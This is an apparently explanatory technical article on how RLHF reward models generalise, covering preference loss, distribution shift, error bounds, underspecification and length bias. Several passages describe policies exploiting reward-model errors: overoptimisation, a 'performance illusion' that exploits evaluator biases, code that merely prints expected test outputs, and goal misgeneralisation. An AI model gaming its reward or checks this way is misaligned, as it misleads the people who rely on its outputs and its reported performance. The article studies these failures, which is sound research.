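# How Reward Models Generalise to Unseen Situations: Theory, Experiments and Explainability

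## Reward models and the situations they were not trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it so that the score predicts which responses people would prefer. They need it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well.

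Reward models are often trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons between responses. A policy can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and during training it soon writes many that are unlike any in the comparisons. Inputs that are rare or absent under the distribution that produced the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A reward model can be badly wrong about them even when it does well on tests drawn from that distribution.

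### From comparisons to a score

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took posts from Reddit, gathered several summaries of each from different models and from the original posters, and paid people to pick the better of two. The public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. They built the reward model by adding one linear layer to a language model that could already write summaries. The layer produces a single number from the network's hidden representation, which is the vector of internal activations it computes from the text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had described nearly the same design, with labellers choosing among four responses instead of two.

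Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

The loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that this rule gives to the labeller's actual choice:

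loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the preferred summary scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of that preference is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores toward the opposite order. Widening the correct gap from 1 to 3 reduces the loss to 0.05, so further training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently can reduce the loss only slightly.

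Developers then check the model on pairs kept out of training. Held-out pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is not a realistic expectation because people disagree about which response is better. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so when accuracy is in the seventies, the shortfall may be due more to the labels than to the model.

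### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which responses come out without changing the language model's weights. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, taken over responses from the new policy and measured in nats. For best-of-N, a common formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compared the formula with exact values and included examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. The formula is therefore a rough estimate, and it is less accurate when N is large relative to the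 number of responses the model is at all likely to give.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary y the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π_start is the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving away. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few favourite outputs, and it keeps those outputs from straying too far from the ones that the reward model saw in training.

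*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the exact policy that maximises this reward. The policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Because of the exponential, a small error in the reward can greatly change the odds of a response. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an unusual kind of response by half a point. Under the optimal policy, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one are e^5, or about 148, times what they should be. The same error on a few rare responses would barely affect held-out accuracy.

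Training has grown more complicated since 2020. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leading models now go through many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning uses math and code problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use reward models for qualities that a program can't check. The last stage of training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined both kinds of reward.

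### What the comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry loss contains only differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Add any number c(x) to every score for prompt x, and it cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The scores would fit the data equally well if a different constant were added for each prompt, so the data do not determine a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

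This freedom is mostly harmless in the two uses above. Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, and in the formula for the optimal policy the factor exp(c(x)/β) cancels when the probabilities are normalised. It causes errors when someone treats a score as an absolute grade, for instance by discarding every response that scores below 2.0, whatever the prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues more generally that items can be meaningfully compared only if similar comparisons in the training data connect them. For example, if labellers compared poems only with other poems, the data do not determine how a poem should score against anything else.

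Responses that never appeared in any comparison are a more serious problem. A neural network uses the same weights to score every response, so fitting the labelled pairs also sets the scores of responses that nobody checked. Zhao gives the example of a labeller who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. We cannot tell from that label how much the labeller valued caution or brevity, or how the same person would judge two much longer answers. A network that rewards caveats and a network that rewards length could both fit it. Many such labels narrow the set of functions that fit, but only within the range of responses that someone sampled. Outside that range, the remaining functions can disagree, which is called underspecification.

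Preference data often contain a narrow range of responses. In synthetic experiments, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that two responses drawn at random for one prompt tend to be very similar. Asking annotators to compare responses across different prompts improved the reward model most when the responses were this similar. This suggests that the number of comparisons is a poor guide to coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the policy will later write.

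### Three ways to leave the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A reward model's input consists of a prompt and a response, and either can shift. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) give each part its own coefficient, one for the distance between the labelled prompts and the prompts in use, and one for the distance between the policy and the model that wrote the labelled responses. They separate the two shifts because they have different causes and remedies. Response shifts can be divided further into those with external causes and those caused by the reward model's own scores.

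A reward model may have to score responses to prompts unlike those it was trained on, such as news articles when its training data came from Reddit posts. This change can have only a mild effect on performance. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their reward model generalised to new datasets. Their largest Reddit-trained policy also wrote news summaries nearly as good as those of similar length from a model trained on news summaries.

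A reward model can meet new kinds of response even when the prompts are familiar. This can happen when developers switch to a newer language model or one that writes in another format. The human summaries in the Reddit data ran from 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces), so a 300-token summary would be a new kind of input even if the post it summarised was ordinary.

**Shift from optimisation.** Training on the reward model's scores changes the policy. This is probably the most dangerous of the three shifts because optimisation favours responses that the reward model scores too high. When the inputs change for an unrelated reason, the reward model may score some responses too high and others too low.

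*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data of the same kind does not necessarily fix this problem. Suppose all the labelled pairs come from the starting policy. As their number grows without limit, training converges to the parameters that best approximate human judgement on that policy's responses. After one update, the policy produces slightly different responses, and the parameters that best approximate human judgement on those are generally different. Adding more pairs from the starting policy does not shrink the gap between the two sets of parameters.

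The argument rests on the stated assumption that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If one did, unlimited data from the starting policy would in principle be enough to find it, since a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero. Zhao points out that these probabilities can be astronomically small. With a real dataset, it hardly matters whether such a setting exists, because the unusual responses are missing either way.

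In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) wanted a reward model that would be accurate about situations the agent had never visited, because its scores must steer the agent toward untried good behaviour and away from untried bad behaviour. They called distribution shift "more severe for the reward model" than for the policy, because fine-tuning can sometimes repair a policy that has stopped working if the reward model still works. A good policy does not supply the judgements needed to repair a faulty reward model, so someone has to collect new labels. They cited only one study of policy repair, so the claim rests more on sound argument than on measurement. They also reproduced an Atari experiment in which a new agent trained against a frozen reward model, and the predicted reward rose while the true game score fell sharply, a pattern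 now known as overoptimisation.

### Failures that look similar

When a policy behaves badly after RLHF, its reward model may have generalised badly, but several other faults can produce similar behaviour and need different fixes.

Ordinary overfitting is the easiest failure to rule out. The network fits its training pairs too closely and does poorly on new pairs from the same source, which shows up as low held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy does not reveal an out-of-distribution failure, because the held-out pairs share the training distribution. Zhao writes the error on a new distribution as the error on the old one plus a term for the change between them. Classical generalisation theory deals with how well a finite sample estimates the first term.

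The labels may be wrong. If tired labellers favour confident-sounding answers, a reward model that learns correctly from their labels will favour them too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot reveal such a bias. It treats each choice as a combination of true quality, the labeller's attention to quality, and a default preference that operates regardless of quality. Suppose labellers pick A over B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Assuming full attention, A may be better by 1 with no default preference, the two may be equally good with a default of 1 in A's favour, or A may be worse by 1 with a default of 2 in its favour. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind can distinguish them. Labelling biases can also affect the policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a "performance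 illusion" in which a policy learns to exploit human evaluation biases, so that its perceived performance differs from its real performance.

In principle, a fairly direct way to tell this case from an OOD failure is to show the offending responses to the same labellers. If the labellers also prefer these responses, the fault is in the labels. If they strongly object to them, the reward model has extrapolated wrongly.

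Hand-written graders fail for yet another reason. A program that marks code by running three tests will pass a solution that merely prints the three expected outputs. This loophole comes from how the program was written, not from a mismatch with training data, because the program has none. An engineer can read the program, find the faulty line and fix it, which is not possible with the weights of a reward model.

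Finally, a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct everywhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent whose only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

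In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that competently pursuing the wrong goal differs from losing ability. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to follow an expert partner through a course of coloured spheres. It got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent followed that partner competently and collected repeated penalties.

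A more recent demonstration, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), uses language models. The researchers first taught a small model to imitate two characters. One answered questions under the label "A" and refused them under "B", and the other did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions under label A only. Accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions under B fell from 0.40 to zero, because training had selected the character that refuses questions under B. The researchers planted both characters on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises naturally.

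To tell goal misgeneralisation from a reward-model failure, one can run the bad output through the reward model. A low score suggests that the policy is at fault, while a high score means that the reward was wrong, either because the labels were wrong or because the model extrapolated badly. Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralisation as a case where two settings of a network's parameters do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Chance and the network's inductive bias (its tendency to settle on some fitting functions over others) determine which setting training produces. This description also applies to reward models, just as well as it does to game-playing agents.

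### What it would mean to explain a score

Leike and colleagues saw an advantage in keeping the reward model separate from the policy, because anyone who understood the reward model would know what the policy was being trained to do. This understanding can take three forms.

One way to explain a reward model's score is to attribute it to parts of the input, for example by deleting each sentence of the response in turn and measuring how much the score falls. Gradients give a quicker estimate, but it is a linear approximation and holds only for small changes.

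Another approach is to examine the features inside the network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can name. One feature might respond to apologies and another to numbered lists. Zhao treats these features as hypotheses that a researcher should test by switching a feature off or strengthening it and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

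The remaining form of explanation is a written reason. Some newer reward models are language models that write out principles or a marking scheme before they give a score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to keep these texts, saying they explain why a response got its reward and make later audits easier. Written reasons are the easiest explanations to read, but reading them cannot show whether the stated reason actually produced the score.

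Zhao says that an explanation of a network should track the computation the network really performs, be understandable to people, and hold beyond the examples on which someone found it. Reward models have the same difficulty with the last requirement, since they too must work beyond the examples they were trained on. An explanation drawn from familiar responses may fail on strange ones, where it would be most useful. Many functions fit the same comparisons, so reward modelling, the theory of generalisation and explainability share the question of which function training picked and whether anyone can tell before it fails.

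## What error bounds guarantee when the data change

Learning theory has an old and reliable guarantee for a model that meets the same kind of data in use as in testing. Suppose a developer measures a reward model's pairwise accuracy on n held-out pairs that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the measured accuracy can stray from the true accuracy on the whole distribution:

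P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 pairs. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

A guarantee based on the training pairs must account for the fact that training chose the function to fit them. For a finite class of H possible functions and N training examples, Zhao proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's training error lies within √[(log 2H + log(1/δ)) / 2N] of its true error. For a reward model with a billion 16-bit weights and the 64,832 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published, the formula limits the gap to about 292, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Other bounds use more refined measures of the class, but Zhao notes that the classical ones become informative only once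 there are about as many examples as parameters. In practice, the usable guarantee for a reward model therefore comes from held-out pairs.

Both guarantees require the test data to come from the distribution of interest. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across domains, so the usual error bound does not hold either.

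### Reweighting the error

To get a limit for the new distribution, we need some link between it and the old one. The simplest link is the ratio of their probabilities. Fix a prompt, and let D(y) be the probability of response y under the process that produced the labelled data, π(y) its probability under the policy, and e(y) the size of the reward model's error on it. Then

average error under π = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ D(y) · [π(y)/D(y)] · e(y) ≤ M · Σ D(y) e(y),

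where M is the largest value of π(y)/D(y). The second step multiplies and divides by D(y), which works only if D gives some probability to everything the policy can write. The last step replaces every ratio by the largest one. It loses nothing when all the error sits on the responses whose probability has grown most, and optimisation pushes toward that case.

For best-of-N with samples from the same model that generated the data, M is at most N, because a response y can be selected only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N·D(y). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can produce far larger ratios. If scores span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy allows a ratio of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

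Suppose a reward model overrates 0.1% of responses by 10 points, enough to put them above all others, and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. A held-out pair contains an overrated response about 0.2% of the time, so accuracy falls by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-N picks an overrated response whenever at least one is among the N draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N.

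| N | KL divergence (nats, usual formula) | Chance of picking an overrated response | Average error of the pick | Bound on that error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 100 |

The bound is nearly exact for small N and within a factor of two at N = 1,000. It becomes uninformative only at N = 10,000, where it exceeds 10 points even though no response is off by more than that.

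Held-out testing would almost certainly miss this flaw. Among 10,000 pairs, about 20 would contain an overrated response, and the resulting drop of 0.2 points is well within the 1.4-point margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, shrinking the margin to 0.2 points would take about 460,000 pairs. The flaw does harm even if the overrated responses are of ordinary quality, because best-of-1,000 would then return one of them 63% of the time.

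Making the errors rarer helps less than one might hope. A policy that wrote only overrated responses, in their original proportions, would be log 1,000 = 6.9 nats from the starting policy. If the flaw affected one response in a million, the distance would be 13.8 nats. A thousandfold reduction in the flaw therefore only doubles the KL divergence needed to exploit it fully. (Experiments have also fitted scaling laws in data size and KL divergence, but those describe typical behaviour and do not bound the worst case.)

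### Splitting up the error of a whole training run

The largest ratio is a harsh measure, because one freak response can make it enormous. Tang and colleagues use a milder version in their 2026 theory of RLHF. They replace the largest ratio with its root mean square over the training data, which they call the coverage coefficient C, and replace the average error with the root-mean-square error:

|average error under the policy| ≤ C · √(mean squared error on the data).

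In the 0.1% example, the root-mean-square error is √(0.001 × 100) = 0.316. For best-of-1,000 without tied scores, C is about 22.4. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 7.1, which is closer to the true value of 6.3 than the earlier bound of 10.

This is one of three parts of the full bound, which limits the gap between the objective a developer measures for a policy and that policy's objective under the true reward.

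The first part is sampling error, which arises because the developer averages scores over only n prompts with K responses each. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this part is about 0.07 at 95% confidence if the developer clips log ratios at 10 (explained below). The second part is reward shift, the product just described. Even if the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution is only 0.05, a C of 22.4 makes this part 1.1, which is more than the whole range of the reward.

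The third part comes from how developers estimate the KL penalty. They use the log ratios of sampled responses and often clip extreme values to keep training stable. Clipping reduces noise but changes the objective, and drawing more samples doesn't correct that change. Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that balances the two effects. In the setting above, that threshold would clip about 4% of the log ratios.

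Dividing the error this way helps decide where to spend money. Adding prompts reduces the sampling part but not the reward-shift part. If all responses cost the same, the bound is tighter for a given budget with one response to each of many prompts than with several responses to fewer prompts.

The bound's assumptions are fairly weak. The process that produced the training data must be able to produce everything the policy writes, C must be finite, and the log ratios must have a finite average size. But the bound also requires knowing the reward model's squared error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge generally can't be determined from preference labels. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward for each prompt, and the true scores needed to calculate the error directly aren't available. The theory also doesn't include a formula for how that error falls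 as labels accumulate, so a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

### A distance made of disagreements

Probability ratios are available when a known language model wrote the responses. They are not available for text from people or from a model whose probabilities nobody recorded. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a distance that needs only unlabelled samples. They studied classifiers trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target. For a reward model, the classifier's task is to say which response in a pair is better, the source is the labelled pairs, and the target is pairs written by the policy. With high probability, every classifier h in the class satisfies

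target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + s + λ.

- The source error is the share of source pairs that h gets wrong, which held-out testing estimates well.
- The divergence d compares how often two classifiers disagree on the source and on the target. It is twice the largest difference that any two classifiers in the class can produce, as measured on the unlabelled samples.
- The sampling term s allows for estimating d from m unlabelled examples in each domain. It equals 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m], where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many points the class can label in every possible way.
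- The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, the one that achieves λ. If both rarely err on the source, they must mostly agree there. Their disagreement on the target can be larger by at most ½d. Since the best joint classifier also rarely errs on the target, h can't do much worse there if d is small.

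The second term is close to a formal measure of underspecification. It is large when two functions in the class agree on the labelled pairs but disagree about what the policy writes. With a flexible network, it is almost always large. For example, best-of-1,000 sampling returns a response from the top 0.7% by score 99.9% of the time. If we treat single responses as the inputs, a class that can separate those responses from the rest has a ½d of about 0.99, so the bound allows nearly any error rate.

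The final term, λ, is zero if the true labelling rule is the same in both domains and belongs to the class, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes. The first condition is plausible because optimising a policy doesn't change what people prefer, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true rule is outside the class. The 2021 paper adds that the bound is practical only when labels are deterministic, which human preferences are not. If even the best classifier disagrees with 25% of labels in each domain, λ is at least 0.5. Adding the source error of 0.25 brings the bound to at least 0.75, which is worse than guessing. Defining the correct answer as the majority's preference avoids this, but then the error can no longer be measured directly from individual labels.

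Ben-David and colleagues did not expect tight numbers. They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, training linear classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones in one product category and then using them in another. As the theory predicts, target error was higher when a simple classifier could easily tell the source category from the target. The ordering of the domains was therefore informative, but the absolute numbers were not. For books and DVDs as sources and clothing as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above one half. They also left s out of their approximation on the grounds that they had plenty of unlabelled reviews, but with their VC dimension of 1,601 and 5,000 reviews, the formula puts s at about 9.7.

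They also showed that the point at which source data stop being useful depends on the ratio of the class's complexity to the squared distance between domains. In an illustration with values close to those of the review data, once there were 3,130 labelled target examples, adding even unlimited source data would make the bound worse. A reward model's target domain changes with every policy update, so the distance between domains changes too, and a distance measured before training does not describe the policy at the end.

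### Coverage and pessimism

The bounds so far apply to any reward model that training produces. A stronger assumption about the reward lets us ask which method of using the data is best. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is linear in a fixed list of d features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only the final layer. The paper also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

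Minimising the usual loss then gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ. Its error shrinks at the rate √(d/n), but only when measured along directions in which the compared responses differ. If no pair in the data differs in some feature, the comparisons contain no information about that feature's weight.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can ruin the resulting policy, using a problem with four possible responses. Their true rewards and features are:

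| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. B is worse than C by one point, but under Bradley–Terry a labeller still prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, so A and B score above C and D. A policy that picks the highest score then chooses A or B and loses at least one point compared with D. More comparisons of A with B don't correct this, because both have the first feature. The theorem gives a conservative lower bound of 0.1 on the average loss for every n above 1.

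The pessimistic alternative scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. In effect, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about the policy's features. With n = 10,000, the penalty on B is about 100 times the penalty on D, because one comparison involves the first feature and 9,999 involve the second. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

D never appears in the data, but the pessimistic method can still find it because D's one active feature is exactly what distinguishes A from B. Coverage in this theory therefore means coverage of features, and the condition applies only to the features of the best policy. Bad responses can be poorly covered because the penalty keeps the policy away from them. The maximum-likelihood policy has no such penalty, so it is exposed to errors about any response it might choose. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching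 lower bound, so no method can improve on this dependence on coverage by more than a constant factor.

Much of this depends on linearity. The 0.1% example could hardly arise in a linear model with well-covered features, because a weight that is right for most responses is right for all of them. A neural network can be right for most responses and still wrong for a small group of them. When Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear rewards, their bound included an error term that does not vanish as n grows, and they listed removing it as an open problem. They also concede that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for a neural network. They regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses the data cover. Taking a low estimate from an ensemble of reward models is another. The KL penalty is crude because it penalises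 any departure from the starting policy, including departures toward responses that the reward model scores correctly.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that the coverage conditions in this line of work rarely hold in practice because real features are too high-dimensional. They keep the linear reward but assume instead that every feature vector splits into a part within the directions explored in training and a leftover part that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They prove that, under this condition, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with no explicit dependence on the number of features.

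The proof relies on algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt barely changes the result. With n training prompts, the guarantee reaches the n^(−1/2) rate after n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent, or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million or a trillion steps, respectively. These are worst-case figures. Simulations with 24 and 32 features followed the predicted rate in n.

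The result is less relevant to reward models than its title suggests. Here n is the number of prompts, and Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every response to them, so there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. The coverage assumption also excludes the case that matters most for distribution shift, in which optimisation leads the policy to responses with features not explored in training. Li and colleagues warn that using such guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward could understate alignment errors.

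### Equal bounds, different failures

For the earlier reward model with an average error of 0.01 points, the ratio bound guarantees that the response chosen by best-of-10 has an average error of at most 0.1 points. This holds wherever the model's mistakes lie and whatever its internal structure, but applying the guarantee requires knowing the model's average error. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 10 points, so the bound does not rule out a serious failure.

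Two reward models with the same bound can have very different actual errors. Suppose a second model underrates 0.1% of responses by 10 points, putting them below all others, and is right about the rest. Its average error is also 0.01, its accuracy falls by at most the same 0.2 points, and its bound for best-of-1,000 is also 10. But best-of-1,000 would choose a misjudged response only if all thousand draws were misjudged, so the model's actual error is practically zero, compared with 6.3 for the first model. Two models that both overrate 0.1% of responses can differ just as much in their effects on a policy. One might overrate long bulleted lists, which would annoy users, while the other overrates invented citations, which would mislead them.

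These inequalities don't separate such cases, because they contain only the size of the error and the distance between distributions. Many functions fit the comparisons, and where the errors occur and whether they are positive or negative depend on which of these functions the network has learned.

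## Which of the fitting functions a neural network learns

### Equal accuracy, different functions

A random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Changing only the seed can change the function that training produces. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their seeds. On average, the copies classified 75.9% of held-out ImageNet photos correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies typically disagreed on about half the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, and on about a quarter of the ordinary photos from the same classes.

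Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, because models that make more errors can disagree more often. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether the copies' accuracies varied more than they would if errors were random. The accuracies did so on ObjectNet but not on ordinary photos.

The same happened with text when the researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90) but differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and accuracy on the similarity task predicted it poorly.

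D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures caused by a misleading pattern that really does help to predict the labels. Any accurate model will use such a pattern, so copies trained with different seeds will all share the fault. The copies will differ when two patterns fit the data equally well. Retraining with new seeds is therefore an easy way to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

Reward models have both problems. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each pretrained model. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet at every size, when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose a summary from the same 16, they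 disagreed more than half the time.

Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen summary significantly lower than those that shared pretraining with the model that chose it. The different choices were therefore not just between near-ties. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. Held-out accuracy had not determined what the policy would be trained toward. Much of the difference came from the pretraining seed, which most developers of reward models never get to vary. The 25 models also shared some errors, so comparing them could not reveal every fault.

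More recently, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found disagreement even among ten reward models with the same pretraining, all built on Gemma-2B-IT. The gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected responses varied substantially across the models, so they differed by more than harmless constants.

### The easier of two features

Across seeds, networks tend to learn simple fitting functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong this bias can be, using images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photo. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

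Shuffling the digits among the test images after training reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photos hardly changed its outputs. The network had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simple feature even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex features could give 100%. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible using that feature alone.

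*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that this kind of evidence depends on artificial data, because nobody had a general definition of a feature in natural data. The paper supplies a definition and proves simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than language models.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer theory, which treats learning as compression and predicts when a network should stop favouring simple rules. A rule's total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to record the labels once the rule is known. A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe, but the labels then take more bits to record.

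Suppose that in preference data, "the longer response wins" predicts 60% of labels and a rule about quality predicts 75%, but the quality rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe. Each label takes 0.97 bits to record under the length rule and 0.81 bits under the quality rule. The quality rule therefore saves 0.16 bits per label, which makes up for its longer description after about 31,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, the length rule compresses the data better. If both rules predicted the labels equally well, the length rule would compress better however many comparisons of the same kind were added.

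Marty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence on a semi-synthetic benchmark. This result is consistent with the digit experiment, where the photo added no predictive power. It is harder to reconcile with the synthetic case in which networks ignored the better features, unless those networks had too little data.

Which function a network learns also depends on how long it trains. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that a two-layer network's features cluster around a few directions early in training, however wide the network is. When only a combination of two inputs predicts the label, this simplicity bias grows stronger later in training. The paper suggests that features from the middle of training may transfer best, and experiments on images support this. If reward models behave the same way,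 the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy might not be the one that scores unusual responses most accurately.

### Length as a shortcut

Response length is an obvious candidate for a shortcut in a reward model. It is easy to compute, while checking whether an answer is correct takes knowledge and reasoning. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models from Llama-7B on three preference datasets:

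| Dataset | Held-out accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT (web questions) | 61.5% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 70% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 80% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for coming close to a target length. The win rates compare each trained policy with the model it started from, and the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only reward did, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive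 padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

This reliance on length is partly a shortcut, which simplicity bias could explain, and partly a pattern that any model would learn from the data. Longer responses won slightly more often in all three datasets, so an accurate model should give length some weight. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in the data, the correlation vanished on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so the skew in the labels was not its only cause.

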